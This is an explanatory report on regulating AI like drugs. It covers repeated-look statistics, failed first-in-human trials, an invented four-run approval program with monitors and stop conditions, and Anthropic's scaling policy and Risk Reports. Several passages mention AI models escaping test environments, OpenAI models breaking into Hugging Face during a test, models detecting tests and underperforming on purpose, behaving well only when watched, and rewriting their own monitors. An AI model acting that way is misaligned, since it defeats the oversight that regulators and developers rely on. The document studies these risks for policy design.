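In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so they may not notice that one group is doing worse. Sponsors often appoint a data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians, who can compare the groups while the trial is running. The board recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor decides.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly can raise the chance of a false positive. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance that a useless drug will appear to have an effect, but that figure assumes they look at the results once. If a board looks five times, after equal batches of patients, and stops the trial as soon as the result passes the usual threshold, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 percent. It would be 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) if the looks were independent, but each look includes all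 the earlier patients, so the results are correlated. The correlation between look *j* and a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth.

The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a correction in 1979 for checking a trial's results repeatedly as data accumulate. It requires very strong evidence at the first look and less at each later one. With five looks, the result at look *k* must be at least 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors from no effect, compared with 1.96 for a single look.

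| Look | Standard errors required | Chance of so extreme a result at this look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false positive across all five looks is then 5 percent again. A trial that runs to the end faces a slightly stricter threshold, 4.1 percent instead of 5.

Monitoring boards often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for success. In December 2006, the board for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, with about 15,000 patients, counted 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a single check of the data would show a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. The board recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended the drug's development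 the same day.

The problem of repeated looks also affects AI developers. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing a safety test, and a developer tests five unsafe checkpoints in turn, releasing the first that passes. The chance of releasing an unsafe model could be from 5 to 23 percent, depending on how correlated the results are. A regulator could limit this risk by fixing the number of attempts in advance and setting a higher standard for each.

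### Two trials that went wrong

A staged system depends on keeping the first exposure small enough to be safe, and on stopping the trial if it proves unsafe. Two European trials, neither supervised by the FDA, show how each safeguard can fail.

On March 13, 2006, doctors at a private research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Two other men received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. The doctors treated the men about ten minutes apart, which left almost no time to see how one man reacted before treating the next. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the antibody had a violent immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. They all survived with intensive care, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

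The British regulator had approved the protocol, and its investigators found no mistake in manufacturing or dosing that explained the reaction. The rules had allowed the doctors to treat all six men in one morning. In 2007, European regulators recommended treating one person first and waiting before treating the next. For high-risk drugs, they also told sponsors to consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, as well as the highest dose safe in animals. When researchers in Russia later tested the same antibody, they started at a dose 1,000 times lower, and nobody suffered similar injuries.

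The second trial took place in Rennes, France, in January 2016. The Portuguese company Bial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system. Volunteers had already taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams and repeated daily doses of up to 20 milligrams without serious harm. The next group took 50 milligrams a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of the six men receiving the drug went to the hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five another dose. The first man died a week after falling ill, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

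French inspectors concluded that the regulator had authorized the trial lawfully. They criticized Biotrial, the company running it, for not finding out how sick the first man was before treating the others, and for taking several days to alert the authorities. Other experts criticized the jump from 20 to 50 milligrams, a dose well above what was needed to block the enzyme. European guidance revised in 2017 covers the later steps of such trials much more thoroughly than before. Under it, sponsors should set a maximum dose and stopping rules in advance, and review the data from one group before moving to the next.

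The American seven-day reporting deadline would have made no difference in Rennes, where the next dose came within a day. A rule that automatically halted dosing while doctors investigated might have helped. The results from earlier groups were also falsely reassuring, because the drug caused no serious harm until the step at which it killed a participant. An AI developer that has safely completed four steps of a program could likewise wrongly assume that the fifth is safe.

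### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing that AI needed an FDA-like system to weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. Other proposals would license model development or the operation of large data centers. Carpenter and Ezell call this shared approach approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. The tests and the decision strengthen each other. Companies test more thoroughly because the regulator can refuse them, and the regulator can set standards for the tests because it needs the results.

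Drug companies also have a continuing reason to behave well. Their newest products tend to be the most profitable, so even a rich company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next drug. A regulator that approved each AI model would have similar leverage, because developers release models often. If it instead approved three years of models at once, it would give up much of that leverage at the start and have to rely on its power to suspend the program.

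*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, is the most detailed attempt to adapt the FDA's methods to AI. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and uses high-risk medical devices as its main comparison. Under its proposal, developers would notify a regulator of large training runs and, before wide release, would have to prove that the model was safe, with the help of outside audits. Use in a critical sector, such as energy, would need a further approval. The nearest equivalent to a clinical trial would be a small, supervised release, for example to vetted researchers. Because nobody yet has good standards for these tests, the regulator would begin with light approval requirements and strong transparency requirements, then tighten the approval requirements as it learned.

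The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, doubts that this can work for general-purpose models. It argues that the FDA's approach fits specific applications best, because a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a known use. Listing every possible harm from a base model in advance may be impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that some risks appear only in applications, but says that by then a dangerous model may already have spread too widely to control. Both are right about different risks, since a hospital can test whether a model allocates doctors' time well but can do little about a model that helps strangers build weapons.

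The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that an approval gate works best after a risk can be identified and before it can spread. For medical products, that point usually comes before distribution to patients. For AI, the institute chose the equivalent point, just before a model becomes widely available, because it considers this the most obvious place for risks to spread. A gate there would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during a test. The institute also recommends advance notice of training runs, which would have let a regulator know the models were coming but would not have contained them.

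### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug regulators know a good deal about how drugs can cause harm. They know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, how to measure the damage, and how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell see no comparable knowledge about catastrophic risks from AI. Experts may be unable to assign probabilities to the dangers they can name, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Testers who attack a model in search of flaws tend to look for familiar ones. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

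The product also has to stay the same long enough for evidence about it to accumulate. A drug's molecule is the same in phase 3 as in phase 1, even if the sponsor changes how it makes the pill. The FDA lets makers of medical software plan some changes in advance, but developers and customers can change an AI model far more. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this makes it hard to tell what counts as a new product, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

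Exposure is much easier to control with a drug than with an AI model. The researchers in Russia could divide the dose of TGN1412 by 1,000, and a harmful drug that fails its trials mostly goes unused. An AI developer can limit how many people use a model, which tools it can reach and how long it runs. These limits don't work like a smaller dose, because a single user may be enough to cause serious damage and a thief who copies the weights escapes all of them.

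Counting users is also misleading because attackers search for the prompt that will make a model dangerous. The calculation that 3,000 patients will probably reveal a one-in-1,000 injury assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial, and nobody goes looking for the patient a drug will hurt most. Three thousand ordinary users could try a model without incident, and its developer would still know little about what a determined attacker could do.

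A model may also behave differently when tested. Carpenter and Ezell note that training might teach an advanced model to behave well only during tests, whereas a liver reacts to a drug the same way inside and outside a trial. More tests of the same kind would then produce more misleading evidence. Drug researchers hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because expectations affect the results. AI testers would have to hide the test itself from the model, and OpenAI already tracks whether its models detect that they are being tested.

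Finally, the risks of most drugs fall only on the people who take them. Trial volunteers consent to those risks, and a review board checks that they are reasonable, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Infectious diseases offer a partial precedent for risks to other people, since some biological products can spread infection and specialists know many of the warning signs. But a dangerous model can do harm in countries whose regulators never reviewed it, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs.

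Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an FDA for AI. Drug regulation developed slowly. The federal law of 1906 let officials remove bad drugs from sale but not block new ones. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. It added a requirement for proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators could also start with reporting rules and learn how to test models before they gain the power to refuse them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that the first severe AI failure could leave conditions that are hard to escape. That danger may justify stricter rules from the beginning for the worst risks.

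## Approving a series of future models in advance

Most of the models in an AI program don't exist when an approver clears the program, whereas a drug stays the same from one trial to the next. But the approver can agree with the developer on how to deal with each model when it arrives. No regulator is known to have approved a program of several frontier models in this full sense. The closest working examples come from medicine and environmental law, and an invented case helps show how far they apply to AI.

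### An invented program of four runs

Suppose a developer asks a regulator to approve four training runs over 18 months, each using twice as much compute as the last. The numbers in this example are invented. An independent laboratory gives each model 200 new hacking tasks and records the share it completes without help. The developer expects the first model to score 15 percent and each doubling of compute to add 10 points, with an error of up to 8 points either way. A real program would need limits for hacking, biology, AI research and other dangers.

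| Run | Earliest start | Most compute (operations) | Highest permitted score | Safeguards due before the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 1 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 25% | Test environments without internet access, and a record of everything the model does |
| 2 | Month 5 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 35% | An automated monitor that catches at least 90% of planted sabotage attempts, after allowing for chance |
| 3 | Month 9 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 45% | Security for the weights that hired attackers fail to break in a month |
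| 4 | Month 14 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 55% | A system that halts every copy of the model within a minute |

The regulator can add up the planned runs on the list and see that it is permitting a total of 15 × 10²⁷ operations, more than half of them in the last run. Without a list, the regulator would be approving the company's general intentions, and nobody could say when the program was finished.

The approval covers four language models trained by the developer's present methods, with up to 5,000 copies in total working for the developer's own staff at once. All compute counts toward the limits, including compute used for reinforcement learning. The approval does not cover models that keep learning after training. It also does not cover releases, each of which needs its own decision. Without a defined scope, the developer could switch methods halfway through. For example, a regulator that had approved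 four pretraining runs in early 2024 and limited nothing else would have had no say over the reinforcement learning that produced o1.

Before each run, the developer must give the regulator evidence that the previous model stayed within its limit, that the top of the forecast range for the next model is no higher than the next limit, and that every safeguard due has passed its test. The developer may begin the run 14 days later unless the regulator objects. Without this requirement, each run would start on its scheduled date, such as month 9 for the third run, whether or not these conditions had been met.

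Stop conditions apply during a training run. The laboratory tests a checkpoint every two weeks, and the developer must pause the run at once if the score passes the limit, if a model gets out of its test environment, or if the monitor fails for more than an hour. Without these conditions, training would continue while the regulator argued for a pause.

Someone also has to tell the regulator when a stop condition has occurred. In the example, the laboratory sends its scores straight to the regulator, and the developer must report any escape within 24 hours. If only the developer saw the scores, the stop conditions would work only if it reported them honestly when it had the strongest reason not to.

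A re-review can be necessary even when the developer has obeyed every rule. If researchers elsewhere discovered that models can recognize the laboratory's tasks as tests and fail them on purpose, the scores would stay well within the limits without showing what the models can do. Meeting the conditions would then no longer protect anyone, so the hypothetical approval bars any new run until the regulator has checked the tests.

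All unused permission expires after month 18. Without this limit, a developer that postponed its fourth run could start it three years later under an approval based on a review of outdated methods.

The last part specifies who may change the plan. The developer may add safeguards at any time, and the regulator may order a pause immediately. Only the regulator may raise a limit, and only after a new review. If the developer could raise the limits itself, it would be most tempted to do so when a model was about to exceed one.

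### An ordinary step and a refused step

The first model scores 17 percent. Adding 10 points for the next doubling gives a forecast of 27 percent for the second model, or 35 percent at the top of the range, which just meets the limit. Outside testers plant 200 sabotage attempts and the monitor catches 191 of them, or 95.5 percent. Allowing for chance, its true detection rate is probably at least 91.7 percent (the bottom of a 95 percent confidence interval), so the monitor passes. The developer files these results, the regulator stays silent for 14 days, and the second run begins.

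The second model scores 33 percent, which is within its limit of 35, and the developer has done nothing wrong. But doubling the compute added 16 points instead of 10. Another 16 points would take the third model to 49 percent, above its limit of 45, with a top estimate of 57. So the regulator refuses the third run, but the developer may keep using the second model on the old terms.

The developer now has two main options. It could shrink the third run from 4 × 10²⁷ operations to about 2.3 × 10²⁷, which would lower the top estimate to 44 percent but make the run barely larger than the second. Or it could ask the regulator to raise the limit in exchange for stronger safeguards, perhaps building the one-minute halt before the third run instead of the fourth. The regulator would then have to review both remaining runs again.

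The refusal might be a mistake. With 200 fresh tasks for each model, the measured gain could be off by chance, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 24 points. At the low end, the third model would score about 41 percent and stay within its limit. More tasks would narrow the range, but some doubt would remain, so the plan has to settle in advance who bears it. This plan puts that burden on the developer. A reviewer who looked only at finished models would have approved the second model and learned about the faster growth only after the third run was over.

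### Three real schemes

Regulators already approve some series of changes, treatments or projects in advance. The schemes differ mainly in how much they leave for later.

| Scheme | Fixed early | Left for later | What forces a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change control plan for an AI medical device | Which changes the maker may make, how it must test them and what results they need | Retraining and testing each new version | A significant change outside the plan or by a different method, or a change to the plan |
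| Platform trial | Shared rules for enrolling patients, measuring results and comparing treatments | Which drugs join, at what doses | Each new drug, or a flaw in the shared rules |
| Programmatic environmental review | The broad effects of a whole program | The effects of each project at its own site | Substantial new circumstances or information about harm, or the passing of five years |

### Medical devices that change under a plan

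The maker of a medical device generally needs the FDA's permission before making a significant change. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that improves with new data. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Once the FDA has authorized the device and its plan, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

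The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes a plan's contents. The maker lists a limited number of specific changes. For each, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and update the devices, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a new version fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or get a court order against the maker. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

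In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker has a plan to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. The retrained model unexpectedly also predicts instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the maker must apply to the FDA again, because its plan contains no method for testing predictions. An AI program would need a stricter rule. A model's unplanned ability to hack into power stations matters whether or not the developer advertises it, so the review should begin when the ability is discovered.

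Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, is an example of a plan in use. The first version looked only at CT scans. The second adds another neural network and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version found 44.6 percent of the cases, up from 41.0 percent, and correctly cleared 88.0 percent of the other patients, up from 86.6 percent. Chance could explain both gains. The plan required only that the new version meet the original targets and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one.

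If a maker compared each version only with the last, a 10-point margin would allow four updates to leave the device 40 points worse than the one the FDA authorized. The FDA recommends testing every new version against both the previous version and the original, and Fibresolve's fixed targets also limit the total decline. The fixed baselines in OpenAI's thresholds serve the same purpose for AI models.

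Few makers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them in 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4 percent) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers could not say why so few makers used them. One likely reason is that a plan helps only with changes the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on a European proposal to adopt such plans, argues that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee them. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider has defined in advance already need no new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give.

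These plans are the closest equivalent to advance approval of future AI models, but they fall far short of it. Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a frontier model has no single intended use. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, but none uses generative AI, as far as the Congressional Research Service could tell in June 2026.

### Trials that add and drop drugs

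In a platform trial, researchers test several drugs under one set of rules, the master protocol, and drugs can join or leave while the trial continues. Researchers often compare all the drugs with one shared group of patients who receive a placebo or the usual treatment. *Platform trials* (Mahar, Webb and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 127 registered platform trials by July 2022, with 823 treatment and comparison groups in total.

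A drug can leave a trial without a new decision by the regulator. The researchers write rules for dropping a drug that is unsafe or isn't working, and for advancing one that succeeds. *Evidence‐Based Approaches to Quality Improvement* describes how, in the breast cancer trial I-SPY 2, researchers stopped assigning new patients to a drug once it had shown enough benefit, and the drug advanced early to phase 3.

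Adding a new treatment to a trial is harder. *The use of complex clinical trials* (Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues, 2026) studied the confidential advice that European regulators gave on 29 complex trials. Sixteen of the trials could add treatments, and 11 of the 29 set no maximum number. Half of the 16 gave no details about when a new treatment could join. Even when the authorities have approved a master protocol that allows new treatments, researchers generally have to submit each addition to them as a substantial change and justify the drug and its dose.

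In the United States, the FDA also expects drugs in the larger trials to have been through earlier human testing. Under its draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), the agency can place a clinical hold on the whole trial if the fault is in the shared rules, or only on the part that tests one drug if the fault is there. The invented AI regulator's decision was similar to the narrower hold, since it refused the third run but let staff keep using the second model. A leak in the sealed test environments, by contrast, would be a reason to stop work on every model that used them.

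European regulators also worried that a promising new drug in one of these trials might attract different patients, making the results for the drugs already there harder to interpret. AI programs could have a worse version of this problem. If a developer lets its third model rewrite the software that monitors the second, the evidence that the second model is safe to use is out of date, even though the second model itself hasn't changed.

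### Environmental reviews of whole programs

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before they decide. An agency that expects many similar projects can study the whole program first and then write a shorter review of each project. In 2012 the Interior Department finished such a study of solar power on public land in six southwestern states and chose 17 zones for development. When companies proposed three solar plants in one of the zones, Dry Lake in Nevada, the department completed its reviews in under 10 months, less than half the time such reviews had taken before.

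Since June 2023, the law has let an agency use the earlier study's analysis in later reviews for five years without checking it again, unless substantial new circumstances or information about harm bear on it. After five years, the agency can still use the analysis, but it must first re-evaluate both the analysis and its underlying assumptions. The rule applies only if people could have challenged the original study in court. CEQ (2014), earlier guidance on these reviews from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, created no binding duties, and the council has since withdrawn it.

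An AI regulator could copy the structure of this rule, but would need a period shorter than five years. A study of AI development from early 2022 would still be within the five-year limit in late 2026, even though it predates ChatGPT. The exception for new circumstances would have applied repeatedly, but each time someone would have had to notice the change and argue that it was substantial. A short expiry date is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

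The environmental law requires agencies to study the harm a project would do, but lets them approve it even if they find that the damage will be serious. The law is therefore a good model for deciding when a reviewer can reuse old analysis, but a poor one for deciding when work must stop.

### Roadmaps for AI development

AI researchers have written plans that cover several generations of models, though no regulator has approved one. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* (2024) as a personal view. It lists what a developer should have achieved for each of three periods: before AI can replace people in every job that can be done remotely, once it can, and after it becomes broadly superhuman. For example, stronger security for model weights has to be ready by the time the early models of the second period arrive.

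Bowman doubted that a developer could write all the conditions at the start. Outsiders have little reason to trust rules that are too vague, but if the rules are too detailed too early, the developer may misjudge which work matters and commit itself to a lot of busywork. For models that could act on their own at nearly human level, he did not expect to be able to list the necessary tests in advance. He proposed setting only broad criteria, which the developer would later have to meet with a safety case. A regulator that accepted this for the later runs of a program would be postponing part of its decision, and it should say so.

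He also suggested a useful test of a company's safety rules, which is to imagine that a rival adopts them and puts someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. Good rules would still make the rival behave safely, or at least make any failure easy to see. The invented program does fairly well on this test where it relies on an outside laboratory's scores, and worse where it relies on the developer to report an escape.

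Other safety researchers have drafted plans that specify what a company would do under different conditions. One rough draft describes a plan for a cautious company that is between one and 12 months ahead of its rivals. By default, the company keeps improving its models until they could take over both AI research and safety work, then uses most of its lead to pause and make them trustworthy. It would pause sooner if it had a larger lead or could not keep control of its models that long. It would build even stronger models before handing over the work if it had found a way to control them. The draft predicts that real companies will behave much less reasonably than this, and says the plan might well end in disaster even if a company followed it.

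A program-level approval needs branches of this kind because a plan with only one path fails when something unexpected happens. However, the draft lets the company decide which branch it is on. A regulator would find it much harder to check whether a company could still control its models than whether a model had scored above 45 percent, and the company would have a strong interest in concluding that it was still in control.

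### Arguments for approving a program, and objections

The most practical argument for approving a series of models in advance is that developers can build safeguards before they need them. In the hypothetical program, the developer knows from the first month that by month 14 it must be able to halt every copy of a model within a minute. OpenAI had no such deadline, and its critics say it still lacked a standard for Critical safeguards when Astra crossed the Critical threshold.

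Bowman objects that the regulator and the developer may prepare for the wrong danger. They can reduce this risk by specifying a result instead of a method. The monitor in the example must catch 90 percent of sabotage attempts, but the developer can replace the technology inside it. Specifying a result doesn't help with a danger nobody has thought of, so advance planning works best for safeguards that almost any powerful model would need, such as secure weights and a reliable way to shut the model down.

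Approving a program also lets the regulator see and limit the total risk, whereas OpenAI's thresholds apply to each model separately. In the example, the limit of 5,000 copies covers all four models together, so a developer that wanted to use the third model widely would have to retire copies of the first two.

However, the regulator may be badly wrong about the total, because the same mistake can affect every model. The FDA's draft on master protocols explains how this happens in platform trials. When several useless drugs share one comparison group, the expected number of false successes is the same as in separate trials, and the chance of at least one is lower. But the chance of several is higher, because every drug looks good if the comparison patients happen to do badly. In the AI example, one laboratory tests all four models, and if its tasks are too easy to recognize as tests, all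 four could hide what they can do. The FDA's remedy is to put more patients in the comparison group. An AI regulator could use a second laboratory that designs its tests separately, which costs more but is probably worth it.

Program-level approval can also cover training and internal use. It could have set conditions, from the start of training, on the OpenAI research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

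Outsiders cannot easily see what happens inside a company. A developer could call extra reinforcement learning on an old model an experiment and leave it out of the program, or run 8,000 copies and report 5,000. Everyone can tell whether a company had permission for a public release, but a breach of the rules on internal use may leave no trace outside the company. Wider coverage is worth having only if the regulator can inspect computing records and staff can report violations safely. Otherwise, the approval might do harm by officially endorsing work that nobody has checked.

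Finally, reviewers don't have to start over each time. The Dry Lake reviews were quick because the department had already studied the zone. The FDA does not intend to reconsider changes that a maker made properly under its plan, even when the maker later applies for something else. An AI regulator with a small staff could spend the time saved on what is new about each model.

When a series of models is approved in advance, any mistake in the first review carries over to every later step, and nobody has the job of looking for it. Both versions of Fibresolve were tested on the same 300 patients, who came from two American hospitals and were 86 percent white. If the first version works poorly for other groups, a comparison on those patients won't reveal it, and the second version can pass with the same fault. There was a good reason to reuse the patients, since it made the comparison between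 versions more precise. An AI regulator would have to pay for both the old tests, to measure how much each model has changed, and some new ones designed by people who had no part in the original approval.

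## Responsible scaling policies as company-run programs

AI companies began making advance promises about future models in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company named abilities that would make a model dangerous and promised to go no further without the safeguards it listed for such a model. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until Anthropic had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

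Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. If tests showed that a model could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security to stop thieves from taking the weights and ASL-3 filters to stop users from getting that help. It had to pause if these weren't ready. The promise applied whenever such a model arrived, so the company could make it without predicting when that would be.

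The 2023 policy was a promise about a whole series of models, but staff could only apply it to one model at a time, by testing whether each had reached a threshold. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, the promise never took effect.

In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. One was trivial, a round of tests that finished three days late. More seriously, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts, and in one area staff had not designed the tests to leave the required safety margin. The margin was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous, but Anthropic concluded that it could not yet predict such a margin with confidence. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. That was probably right for the models of 2024, but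 the margin was supposed to protect people from the next model.

### From lists of safeguards to arguments

Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy by July 2026, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Sets safety levels and the safeguards each one requires |
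| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Drops tests fixed in advance and asks staff to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Splits that threshold in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
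| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrites the policy around a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April 2 to May 26, 2026 | Clarify the AI research threshold, narrow the one for new biological weapons, and give an independent trust a say in outside reviews |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again and requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report |

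Over these versions, Anthropic specified less and less in advance. It dropped fixed tests in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them. In 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models would need because it found such lists too rigid. It instead described the argument that a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. Anthropic's experience supports Bowman's worry in *The Checklist* that detailed rules would commit a company to the wrong work.

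This flexibility makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. They can verify that a company has a particular safeguard, but honest experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to eventually judge the arguments.

The original rule did have an effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and the company credits the policy with getting them built. But eight days before the model's release, it had loosened the security standard, arguing that misuse by large numbers of people was a more likely danger than theft by insiders. That may be correct, but a company that can change its own conditions just before they apply is much less constrained than one that needs a regulator's consent.

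The thresholds for AI research were harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic still believed that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower of the two, but it found this increasingly hard to establish and the assessments more subjective than it wanted. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. These reports grew out of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for future duties under the policy.

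The pilot risk report came closer to program-level approval than the policy itself did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman and colleagues argued that the risk from two existing models was very low and that the same conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope. An approver who accepted such an argument could clear models before they were trained, and the developer would need a new argument only for a model outside the scope.

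Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy centered on regular reports. Anthropic also separated the plans it would carry out regardless of what its competitors did from the stricter standards it thought the whole industry should meet. It no longer promised to meet those stricter standards alone.

### Risk Reports and the decisions based on them

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models as of a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports, including, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes a system card but not a new Risk Report. Staff may assess similar models together if they can justify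 the grouping.

For each kind of danger, Anthropic staff set out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Once the company has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either maintain it or report the change, usually in the next Risk Report. This condition carries over from one model to the next, as a program-level approval would require. However, the company can drop a safeguard and report the change months later.

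Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether the development and deployment that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

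In this decision, two executives review several models and the company's plans together and let the work continue. It resembles a program-level approval that comes up for renewal at least twice a year, except that the executives don't have to say which future models the permission covers or what result would end it.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than the models already analyzed in public.

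The 30 days run from the determination, so a model can be in use for much longer before the public learns about it. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on March 1, and its staff start using a much riskier model on March 10. If the company determines on April 1 that the model is riskier, the analysis is due on May 1, more than seven weeks after staff began using it. In the next Risk Report, due by September 1, Anthropic must then explain how it made the March decision and whether that decision still looks reasonable. This review can improve later decisions, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the March one.

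Anthropic said in its safety roadmap that the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, permit temporary internal use of a model before its alignment audit was complete, provided that staff finished the audit and sought a second approval within a reasonable time. The company retired the goal containing this promise in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The policy itself still requires the company to look back at internal deployments.

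Anthropic published one of the separate analyses in April 2026, for its model Mythos Preview. It rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It thought that these errors posed little danger with Mythos Preview but that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. Someone approving only the release could accept this because the model was probably safe, but someone approving the program would want to know when Anthropic would fix the errors and whether it would delay the next training run until then.

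Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic must arrange one if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic gives the reviewers the nearly complete report and asks for public comments within 30 days, but even critical reviewers have no power to stop the company.

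### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The roadmap is a public list of safety work with target dates. Anthropic describes the entries as ambitious but achievable, calls them goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade itself publicly. The main penalty for missing one is harm to Anthropic's reputation, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company itself says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

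The roadmap lists no training runs, so an approver can't tell from it how many models Anthropic intends to train, how large they will be or when training will start. It is therefore only part of what an approver would need to approve a program. In the hypothetical four-run program, the developer had to show that each safeguard worked before a particular run could start. Anthropic's safeguards are scheduled by calendar date, and nothing in the roadmap would hold back a dangerous model that arrived before they were ready.

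By late October 2026, Anthropic had closed seven pieces of work from the roadmap, some of which it had added along the way.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; Anthropic chose not to set a follow-up goal |
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | April 1, 2026 | Started two by April 2 |
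| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Counted as met on July 8 |
| Study how the company could work under extreme security | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Automate the search for ways around the biological and chemical weapons filters | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
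| Check training data and models systematically against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |

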